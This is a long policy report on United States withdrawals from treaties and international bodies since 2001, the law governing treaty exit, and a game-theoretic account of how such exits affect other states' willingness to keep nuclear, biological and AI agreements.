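# United States withdrawal from international agreements and its effects on nuclear, biological and AI rules

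## The treaties at stake and what the United States has left

The United States helped write most of the agreements that govern nuclear and biological weapons, and it led the creation of the United Nations in 1945. Since 2001 it has also left, declined to join, let expire or stopped funding a growing number of international agreements. Some presidents have reversed their predecessors' exits, but the pace of exits rose sharply after Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. By December 2026 the United States was outside the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, had no treaty in force with Russia limiting nuclear arsenals, and had begun to leave 66 other bodies. Over the same years governments drafted their first common texts on artificial intelligence, and the American record on older treaties affects how much other governments will expect from an American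 signature on a new one.

### Regimes for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI

A regime is a treaty together with the bodies, inspections, meetings and habits that make it work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, depends on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visit reactors and account for nuclear material, on a review meeting of the parties every five years, and on supplier states' controls on nuclear exports. A government can remain a party to a treaty and still weaken the regime by withholding money or staying away from meetings. It can also keep to terms it never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic arms in 1979, and both broadly stayed within its limits until 1986, although the US Senate never approved it.

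Under the NPT, in force since 1970, five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have nuclear weapons and have promised to pursue disarmament, while all other parties have renounced such weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its exit in 2003. The United States remains a party to the NPT but is now outside four other treaties that it negotiated mainly with Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, on the reasoning that each side would otherwise build more warheads to overcome them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both countries to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed more than thirty states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. New START, signed in 2010, capped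 each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it. It has no inspectorate. It relies on a support office of a few people in Geneva, review conferences, and yearly declarations about laboratories and outbreaks, which many parties never submit. For several years in the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets, and the talks collapsed. The United States remains a party to the convention.

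Governments have so far agreed on few binding rules for AI. Most of the texts are political declarations, which create no legal duties. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign the closing statement. The Biden administration signed a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in September 2024, but it provides for no inspections of frontier models. Because there are no inspections to refuse and hardly any dues to withhold, the United States retreats from AI agreements mostly by not signing them or not attending meetings.

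### Five forms of retreat

Press reports tend to call all of these steps "withdrawals", which hides differences in what a government has done and how easily a successor can undo it.

Withdrawal in the strict sense is a party's formal departure from a treaty or organisation under its rules. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement this way, notifying the UN Secretary-General on 27 January 2025, with the exit taking effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). It had also left once before. Trump announced that first exit in June 2017, it took effect on 4 November 2020, and Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026).

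A treaty lapses, with no announcement required, when it reaches its expiry date and nobody renews it. New START ended this way on 5 February 2026.

When the United States refuses to join an agreement, other governments are left with a text they may have shaped around American wishes. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and George W. Bush rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. A state outside an agreement can also work against it. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, and since July 2026 the Trump administration has urged members to leave. Four have since moved to do so, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave*.

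A country that suspends its obligations under a treaty stops carrying them out but remains a party. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, the same day it gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The suspension immediately freed it from limits that would otherwise have applied until August.

The last form is the hardest to put a date on, because the government stays in but stops paying or taking part. American law forbids funding UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States withheld its dues from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, from the 2012 fiscal year until it withdrew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. In November 2026 it failed for the second year running to appear for the UN's review of its human rights record. All 193 member states must undergo that review, and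 no other has missed it twice, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). The State Department replied that it had already left the UN Human Rights Council, but leaving the Council does not end the duty to undergo the review.

At the end of April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion to the UN's regular budget, 73% of members' unpaid contributions, and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). At the end of that month it still owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United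 Nations Issues* (2026). Part of that debt predates Trump. Since 1994 Congress has capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, which is less than the UN charges, so some of the bill goes unpaid even when relations with the UN are good.

The table lists the main American steps since 2001. Disputes over who first broke or left an agreement mainly concern the treaties with Russia. In those cases, Washington says it left an agreement Moscow had already broken, and Moscow denies it.

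| Date | Agreement or body | Form | What happened, and who moved first where that is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Kyoto Protocol | Refusal to join | Bush rejected a text that Clinton had signed |
| July 2001 | Inspection protocol to the BWC | Refusal to join | The United States rejected the draft; several other governments also had doubts |
| December 2001 | ABM Treaty | Withdrawal, effective June 2002 | The United States moved first, citing missile threats from smaller states |
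| May 2002 | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Refusal to join | Bush disowned Clinton's signature |
| 2011 to 2018 | UNESCO | Non-payment, then withdrawal | Biden rejoined in 2023 |
| June 2017 | Paris Agreement | Withdrawal, effective November 2020 | Biden rejoined in February 2021 |
| May 2018 | Iran nuclear deal | Withdrawal, from a political text with no exit clause | The IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping the limits; Trump called the terms too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
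| February 2019 | INF Treaty | Suspension, then withdrawal in August 2019 | Disputed. Washington had accused Moscow since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and NATO agreed. Moscow denied it and pointed to American launchers in Romania |
| May 2020 | Open Skies Treaty | Withdrawal, effective November 2020 | Disputed. Washington cited Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia denied a breach and left in 2021 |
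| July 2020 | WHO | Notice of withdrawal | Biden cancelled it in January 2021 |
| November 2023 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Suspension | Russia left first; NATO members then suspended |
| 2023 to 2026 | New START | Suspension, then lapse | Russia suspended first, in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. Washington then withheld its own data |
| January 2025 | Paris Agreement and WHO | Withdrawal, effective January 2026 | The United States moved first in both |
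| February 2025 | UN Human Rights Council; the UN agency for Palestinian refugees | Withdrawal; end of funding | Executive Order 14199, which also began the wider review |
| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI summit | Refusal to join | Britain also declined |
| July 2025 | UNESCO | Withdrawal, effective at the end of 2026 | Third American exit, after those of 1984 and 2018 |
| January 2026 | 66 bodies | Mixed | Memorandum of 7 January |
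| February 2026 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) | Withdrawal, effective 27 February 2027 | Formal notice following the memorandum |
| September 2026 | Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) | Withdrawal | Only Russia and Belarus had left before |

### The memorandum of 7 January 2026

The largest single step began on 4 February 2025 with Executive Order 14199. Trump ordered the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty to which it was a party, and to identify those that ran against American interests. After Rubio reported, Trump discussed the findings with his cabinet. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing agencies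 to leave 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it "as soon as possible". He added that he was still reviewing further findings. The administration had not published Rubio's report when IDDRI, a French policy institute on sustainable development, examined the list that month.

The memorandum did not itself end any membership. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that it instructs American agencies to pursue withdrawal, and that most of the 66 entries are neither treaties nor organisations. Many of the 35 non-UN entries are informal groupings. Most of the 31 UN entries are offices or programmes inside the UN, such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs, in which the United States has no separate membership to give up. For these, Trump defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part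 or to pay as far as the law allows. Almost half of the 66 entries therefore amount to staying in without paying or taking part. Galbraith adds that the regular dues remain a legal obligation, and that a member may not choose which UN offices its share supports.

The UNFCCC is the most important of these agreements. It is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, the Senate approved it in 1992, and every other country belongs to it. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) records that the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, so it remains a party until 27 February 2027. A future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC before returning to the Paris Agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change matters because American government scientists helped write its assessments, which courts and regulators elsewhere rely on. TerraDaily's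 *Trump's withdrawal list masks US pullback from climate, security and development bodies* (2026) also counts the Asian anti-piracy agreement, the Global Counterterrorism Forum, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN Population Fund among the exits with practical consequences.

The same article calls much of the remainder obscure, dormant or marginal, but doesn't identify the dormant bodies. The marginal ones could include the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. Washington had already cut funding for a few in August 2025, including the Colombo Plan Council and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History. IDDRI estimates that all the withdrawals announced between January 2025 and January 2026 account for about 4% of what the United States gave international organisations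 in 2023.

The list does not include any nuclear treaty, the BWC or the IAEA. Three entries do concern the security and technology regimes. One is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their yearly trade in tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Another is the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research since the 1990s. The third is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that the United States chaired in 2023 and that has lately worked on guidelines for governing AI, according to *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026).

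The United States keeps its veto in the Security Council and still belongs to 11 of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, by the Congressional Research Service's count, which already excludes UNESCO. It remains in the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. to exit 66 international organizations in further retreat from global cooperation* (2026), American officials want more influence in the International Telecommunication Union, the International Maritime Organization and the International Labour Organization, where they see themselves competing with China over standards. Of these three, the telecommunication union matters most for this report because governments negotiate technical standards there.

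### The case for leaving and the reply to it

The administration's argument starts with sovereignty. In *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations*, Secretary of State Rubio (2026) says that a practical framework for cooperation grew into "a sprawling architecture of global governance", whose bodies try to constrain American choices. He also objects to lending them "the legitimizing weight of our participation". This point is more interesting than the one about money because it implies that an American seat helps a hostile body even when the United States loses every vote.

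In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House also objects to cost, citing billions of dollars spent on the listed bodies for little return. IDDRI's 4% figure suggests that the savings from these exits are modest, but the wider complaint has a basis because the United States gave the UN system $14.27 billion in 2024, about three times as much as Germany, the next largest donor. The administration also says that some bodies work against American interests, but Galbraith notes that neither the memorandum nor the press material explains the objection to any individual entry. The State Department was more specific when the United States left GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitor, in September 2026. It said that membership brought no tangible benefit to national security and that visa bans and sanctions were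 better tools, according to Gulf News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*.

In arms control, the strongest reason for leaving is that a treaty may bind one rival and leave out another. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, he complained of Russian cheating and also of China, which had never joined and was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. Whether leaving was the right response depends on whether the threat of exit can bring a third country into negotiations, and China has so far declined to negotiate limits with the United States and Russia. The administration still presents a broader treaty as possible. In November 2026 the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said there could be a new one with all the nuclear powers, according to the Russian state agency РИА Новости's *В США допустили появление нового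 договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

Critics concede part of this. IDDRI, for example, complains of overlapping mandates and consensus rules that produce deadlock. Withholding money has also worked before. In the late 1990s Congress tied the payment of overdue UN dues to reforms and won a lower American share of the budget. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is 15% smaller than the 2025 budget, surely in part because of American pressure, but a cut forced by a cash shortage is not the same as a reform. The United States also intended to remain a member when it bargained in the 1990s.

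The critics' main reply is that a country that leaves loses its influence over the rules and its reputation for reliability, while the rules continue without it. Linzer and Bhatia cite the UN Cybercrime Convention. Russia proposed a global treaty in 2017 with the support of China and Iran, and the United States and its allies, partly by coordinating through the Freedom Online Coalition, negotiated the 2024 text into a compromise they disliked less. This is only one negotiation, and nobody can show what the text would have looked like without the United States, but it does answer Rubio's point about legitimacy, because a country can also use its seat to weaken a rival's proposal. The damage to the United States' reputation for reliability may outlast the exits. Galbraith expects that a later president will be able to rejoin every listed body that still exists, but that it will be much harder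 to persuade other governments that the United States will then stay. She thinks the remedy is a less partisan and more engaged Congress.

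## How a state legally leaves a treaty

Most treaties contain a clause on how a party may leave, and a government that follows it leaves legally. The Paris Agreement has a typical one, which the United States has used twice. Once the agreement has been in force for a party for three years, that party may send written notice of withdrawal to the UN Secretary-General, who, as depositary, keeps the official text and passes on messages about it. The withdrawal takes effect a year after he receives the notice.

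These delays slowed the first US withdrawal. The agreement had been in force only since November 2016, so Trump had to wait more than two years after announcing the exit before he could send the notice. The one-year notice period then delayed the exit until the day after the election Trump lost (Huikuri 2023). When Biden rejoined, a new three-year wait began, but it had ended by the time Trump took office again.

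Other treaties have looser or stricter withdrawal terms. Members of the International Monetary Fund may leave at any time. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

### Notice periods and the duties that remain

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection and found an exit clause in 60% of them. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. The law professor Laurence Helfer, who reports these results in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), cautions that most of the sampled treaties are bilateral, which may have affected the figures. Koremenos (2016) analysed a larger sample in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* and found a withdrawal clause in 70% of agreements.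 Thirteen agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause (which lets a state set some duties aside for a time) and no expiry date.

Notice periods are most often twelve or six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four months for an AI treaty, which it places at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data. The NPT's three months is therefore short by general standards. Koremenos and Nau argue that long notice stops a government from leaving just in time to break a rule. Koremenos later found longer notice periods in treaties whose parties are tempted to cheat, according to *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019). The main arms control treaties don't fit this pattern, with notice periods of three to six months. Their negotiators presumably cared more about getting out quickly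 if a rival broke the limits.

During the notice period, the departing state must still meet all its treaty obligations, and it may withdraw its notice at any point before the exit takes effect. Governments sometimes use the period to bargain. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, complaining that the union's rates made it too cheap to send parcels from China. It rescinded the notice a year later, after the members let it set its own rates, as Galbraith (2020) records in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*.

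A state that has left a treaty still answers for breaches it committed as a party. It is also still bound by customary international law, the unwritten rules that apply to states whether or not they have signed anything. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed there before that date. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant.

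Treaty exits are more common than the few famous cases suggest. Helfer counted 1,546 between 1945 and 2004, although they came from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements he examined.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

If a treaty doesn't set its own rules for withdrawal, the default rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The convention also doesn't cover the NPT, because it applies only to treaties that its parties concluded after it entered into force for them. Governments nevertheless treat most of its rules as customary law.

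Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Under Article 56, the presumption is that a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise among the lawyers who drafted it. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed letting states leave alliances and trade treaties, but he listed disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely.

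In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause and so was presumed not to allow withdrawal. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, and the Secretary-General took the view that North Korea would need every other party's consent. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee. Practice is looser for international organisations. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the WHO, which also has no exit clause, and returned some years later, paying part of the dues they had missed. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed.

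Under Article 62, a state may leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. It may not rely on a change that its own breach caused. These conditions are very hard to meet. Hungary cited the fall of communism, among other changes, to get out of a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, but lost at the International Court of Justice in 1997.

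A state has a stronger legal basis for leaving a treaty if another party has breached it. Article 60 allows one side of a bilateral treaty to suspend or end it if the other side commits a material breach, and the United States relied on this rule when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019.

### North Korea and the "extraordinary events" clause

Few treaties require a state to explain why it is leaving, but arms control treaties usually do. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The BWC has nearly identical wording. The departing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. The notice period gives other governments time to respond, but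 the Council is not obliged to act.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA, suspecting that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared, asked to inspect two undeclared sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the IAEA's demand. After talks with the United States, it announced on 11 June, one day before the exit would have taken effect, that it was suspending the withdrawal. On 10 January 2003, weeks after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it declared that the suspension was over and that the exit would take effect the next day, on the grounds that 89 of the 90 days of notice had passed in 1993.

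North Korea's claim that it could resume its 1993 notice in 2003 is doubtful. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but does not provide for pausing one and resuming it ten years later. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give the other parties three months' notice again in 2003 and could not have left before 10 April. Some governments also doubted that it could use the withdrawal clause to escape the consequences of breaches it had committed as a party.

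Nobody with authority to settle these questions has done so. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed any action and the Council did nothing before April. Later meetings of NPT parties left North Korea's status open, and at some of them the chair kept the country's nameplate. The formal record is less definite than Finke's statement that the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that it had never properly left, and also that it return to the treaty, which suggests that it had. The dispute made little practical difference, since the inspectors had already gone.

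### Who decides in the United States

International law lets each country choose who decides to leave a treaty. A letter from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister is enough to give notice, and other governments need not ask whether the sender followed domestic law. Some constitutions require a vote. Moldova's parliament must approve any exit. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, so the government revoked its notice.

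The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but it has no rule on ending them. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the mainstream legal view is that the president may leave a Senate-approved treaty alone if international law allows the exit and if neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute limits it. Presidents have done so for decades with little resistance from Congress, which is the main argument in favour. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 2018 that the president has no general power to end international agreements alone, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*. Several environmental organisations hold that the Senate must approve an exit just as it approved entry, and considered suing over the climate convention,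 according to Sierra Club's *What's Next for Global Climate Action After Trump's Treaty Pullout?*

The Supreme Court has come close once to deciding whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave Taiwan the required year's notice that he was ending their 1954 defence treaty, so that he could recognise the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial judge sided with them, but the appeals court sided with Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw the case out without hearing argument. Four of the nine justices called the dispute a political question that judges could not resolve, though Michael Gerrard, a climate law professor at Columbia, attributed that view to the Court as a whole in Inside Climate News's *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars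 Debate*. Lewis Powell, whose vote helped end the case, thought the suit premature because Congress had not formally challenged the president. His reasoning would allow a court to rule if Congress did so.

The UN climate convention is the best current test of whether a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, because the Senate approved it, unanimously, in 1992. By contrast, Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority in 2016, so hardly anyone disputes that a president can also leave it that way. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) treats leaving and rejoining the convention as separate constitutional questions, both unresolved. On Verfassungsblog, Galbraith calls it "untested but feasible" for a later president to rejoin using the Senate's 1992 resolution. The United States would then be a party again 90 days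 after filing the papers, according to NRDC's *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements*. Other lawyers believe that the exit used up the Senate's consent and that rejoining needs a new two-thirds vote, which would be very hard to win.

Galbraith's view seems more likely to prevail in practice. Gerrard points out that if courts treat leaving as a political question, they may treat rejoining the same way, and then no judge would stop a president from rejoining. Some senators appear to take the possibility seriously. The U.S. Senate's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in January and sent to committee, would require Senate consent to enter or re-enter any climate agreement. The bill would be unnecessary if the law already required that consent.

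Rejoining would also be harder to undo quickly, because the convention has the same three-year wait as the Paris Agreement. If a new president rejoined in early 2029, neither that president nor a successor could withdraw the country again before the spring of 2033.

### What Congress can do

Congress can influence withdrawals through funding and statutory conditions, but it has trouble enforcing either. For example, Trump gave the year's notice required by the 1948 law on the WHO, but the United States left in January 2026 without paying its arrears.

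The closest precedent in arms control is the Open Skies Treaty. In December 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of leaving, and to certify that leaving served national security. Trump signed the law, but in May 2020 his administration gave notice to the other parties without waiting the 120 days. In September 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power over treaties. Nobody enforced the requirement, and the exit took effect before Biden took office. If the administration had waited, the six-month notice period would have run until about March 2021, and Biden could have revoked the notice. He might not have done so, because he decided in May 2021 not to rejoin,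 citing Russian violations.

A stronger statute, enacted in December 2023, bars the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, and forbids spending money on an unauthorised exit. Marco Rubio co-sponsored it as a senator. A president who defied it would probably face a more serious lawsuit than Carter did, because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that courts can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally limits the president's powers in foreign affairs.

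The Congress elected in the midterms of 3 November 2026 first meets on 3 January 2027, eight weeks before the exit from the climate convention takes effect. Congress cannot revoke the notice of withdrawal; only the executive can. A majority in either chamber can hold hearings and refuse to pass spending bills that lack conditions on further exits. A new statute needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and no party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. The realistic course for whichever party controls a chamber is to attach notice requirements to defence or spending bills that the president wants to sign, as Congress did with Open Skies and NATO. A formal objection from both chambers would also answer Powell's complaint that Congress had not acted.

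### Leaving a political declaration

None of this procedure applies to a political declaration. The Vienna Convention covers only agreements "governed by international law", and governments choose declarations in order to stay outside it. The Iran nuclear deal was a political declaration, so Trump could leave it in 2018 by announcing that the United States was withdrawing. The lack of a procedure later caused confusion, because a binding Security Council resolution had endorsed the deal and let its participants restore UN sanctions on Iran. In 2020 the United States claimed that it was still a participant for that purpose, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim.

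A government can stop following the Bletchley Declaration without giving notice, so other signatories may learn of the change only from its conduct. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but it can end that duty by making clear that it doesn't intend to join. The Bush administration did this with the Rome Statute in 2002, in a short letter to the UN Secretary-General.

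## How one state's exit changes what other states will promise

A government that leaves a treaty, even lawfully, may later find it harder to persuade other governments to sign new agreements. Most agreements require governments to accept burdens now in return for benefits over many years, so a government will sign only if it has reason to expect the other side to keep its promise. Since an American president can usually take the country out of a treaty alone and within a year or so, partners have to judge the current president and also guess what the next one will do.

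### A treaty as a repeated game

Political scientists often model arms control as a prisoner's dilemma that two governments play repeatedly. Suppose the United States and another country have agreed to limit a weapon. In each round, each government complies or cheats. If both comply, each earns 3 points (the reward, R). A government that cheats while the other complies earns 5 (the temptation, T) and leaves the other with 0 (S). If both cheat, or if the treaty ends, each earns 1 (P). In a single round, cheating always earns more than complying, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Over many rounds it may earn less, because the victim will stop complying too.

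Each round lasts one presidential term. The other government values a point next term at d times a point now, where d is between 0 and 1. Between rounds, there is a chance q that the United States leaves for domestic reasons, such as the election of a president who dislikes the treaty. If it leaves, both countries earn 1 point in every later round.

Now compare the other government's two options, counting only what it earns above the 1 point per round it would get with no treaty. If it cheats, it gains 4 extra points (T − P) once, and cooperation ends for good. If it complies, it gains 2 extra points (R − P) this term, and 2 more in each later term that the treaty survives. Each further term is worth d(1 − q) times the one before it, so the whole stream adds up to (R − P) / (1 − d(1 − q)). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

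(R − P) / (1 − d(1 − q)) ≥ T − P,

which rearranges to

d(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

The table shows the result for d = 0.6, with the basic 1 point per round added back into the totals.

| Chance that the United States leaves each term (q) | d(1 − q) | Total from complying | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 6.85 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 6.35 | 6.50 |

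If the risk that the United States will leave a treaty is 10% per presidential term, the other government complies, but at 20% it cheats. The threshold is one exit every six terms, or 24 years. The United States has complied throughout, and the other government's only reason for cheating is that it expects the treaty to end too soon to be worth protecting.

The threshold depends heavily on d. A value of 0.6 per term means discounting the future by about 12% a year, which is rather impatient. With an interest rate of 5% a year, d would be about 0.82, and the government would go on complying until the risk of exit reached 39% per term. So we can't conclude from the model that recent American exits are frequent enough to ruin any particular treaty. It does suggest that they do more damage with partners who are impatient or who stand to gain a lot from cheating.

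The model also leaves out several things that negotiators can change, including how quickly cheating is detected. In the game, a cheat has a full term of advantage before the other side reacts. If inspectors or satellites exposed cheating within a year, each round would last a year, and even the government facing a 20% risk of exit would comply (its yearly figure would be 0.83, well above the same threshold of 0.5). Good verification can therefore make up for considerable doubt about whether a partner will stay.

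Side payments can also help. If the United States offered its partner benefits that raised the reward from 3 to 3.2 for as long as the treaty lasted, the threshold would drop to 0.45 and the partner would comply at q = 0.2. Notice periods matter too, because the game assumes that no state is surprised by an exit. If the United States left without warning and its partner complied alone for a term, the tipping point would fall from about 17% to 13%.

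Finally, most treaties have more than two parties. When one party leaves, the others can keep cooperating and earn more than 1 point each, so the exit hurts them less. But they find it harder to punish a single cheat, because they can't stop complying towards one country without also hurting the rest.

### Where a government gets its estimate of the risk

In the game, q is given, but real governments have to estimate it, and scholars disagree about how much a country's past exits should affect the estimate.

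The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments keep even inconvenient agreements because breaking one makes it harder to get others. Andrew Guzman, a law professor, built a general theory of international law on a similar idea in *How International Law Works* (2008). If they are right, leaving a climate agreement should make other countries warier of an arms agreement with the country that left.

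George Downs and Michael Jones replied in 2002 that a state has several reputations rather than one. In their view, a state that breaks one agreement gives partners reason to doubt its commitment to another only if the same pressures bear on both and it doesn't value the second more. American coal and oil interests push against climate treaties but have little to do with alliances, so Japan needn't conclude from the Paris exits that the United States would abandon their alliance. Others, including Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, attach reputation to the leader. They argued in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that foreign governments can refuse to cooperate with a leader who breaks his word and start afresh with his successor.

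Daryl Press and Jonathan Mercer are more sceptical about reputation in general. Press studied crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its power and what it had at stake, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances, so only behaviour they dislike creates a reputation. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, gives reasons to be careful with such null results. For example, officials may not write down what everyone in the room already knows, and past behaviour may shape their beliefs about what an opponent has at stake.

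Press and Mercer were also writing about threats in a crisis, which differ from promises in a treaty. Mercer's theory is less reassuring for a country that leaves treaties than it first appears. The remaining members usually dislike the exit, so under his theory they would blame it on the leaver's character.

The American record so far seems to fit Downs and Jones best. The United States has stayed in the NPT through 14 presidential inaugurations. Three inaugurations have taken place since it joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, and two of them led to an exit. A partner that applied the Paris rate to the NPT would greatly overestimate the risk of an American exit, and the NPT rate would lead it to greatly underestimate that risk for a new agreement that only one US political party supported.

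### What leaving has cost other countries

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), a statistical study, reports that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7–8% fewer agreements with it. The study finds no such change among countries outside the treaty.

Schmidt used the UN's register, which for 1945 to 2010 contained 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications. He found 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed, and studied the 222 in which that state was the first to leave, since one departure can prompt others. For each exit he compared treaty members with similar non-members, matching them on power, level of democracy, trade with the leaver and earlier record of joining treaties with it. He then counted the treaties each country ratified per year, including only those the leaver had already joined, so a drop in the count has to come from the other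 countries' decisions.

Over the seven years after an exit, members joined 7.9% fewer of these treaties, relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The gap opened only after the exit, which counts against the idea that the withdrawal was only a symptom of already worsening relations.

The lack of reaction among non-members fits poorly with the general theory of reputation, because exits are public and every government could have drawn the same lesson. Schmidt thinks members react because the breach harms them directly. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, for instance, the other participants expressed disappointment, while Japan and Australia, which had not taken part, responded much more mildly. But nearly every country belongs to the WHO and the UN climate convention, so leaving either one offends almost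 everyone.

Schmidt also found larger effects when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had many members and when it was the charter of an international organisation. Recent American exits fit this description fairly well. Exits from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation in other fields, while exits from human rights and environmental agreements did so much less. This suggests that leaving the Paris Agreement would harm arms control less than leaving a security treaty would.

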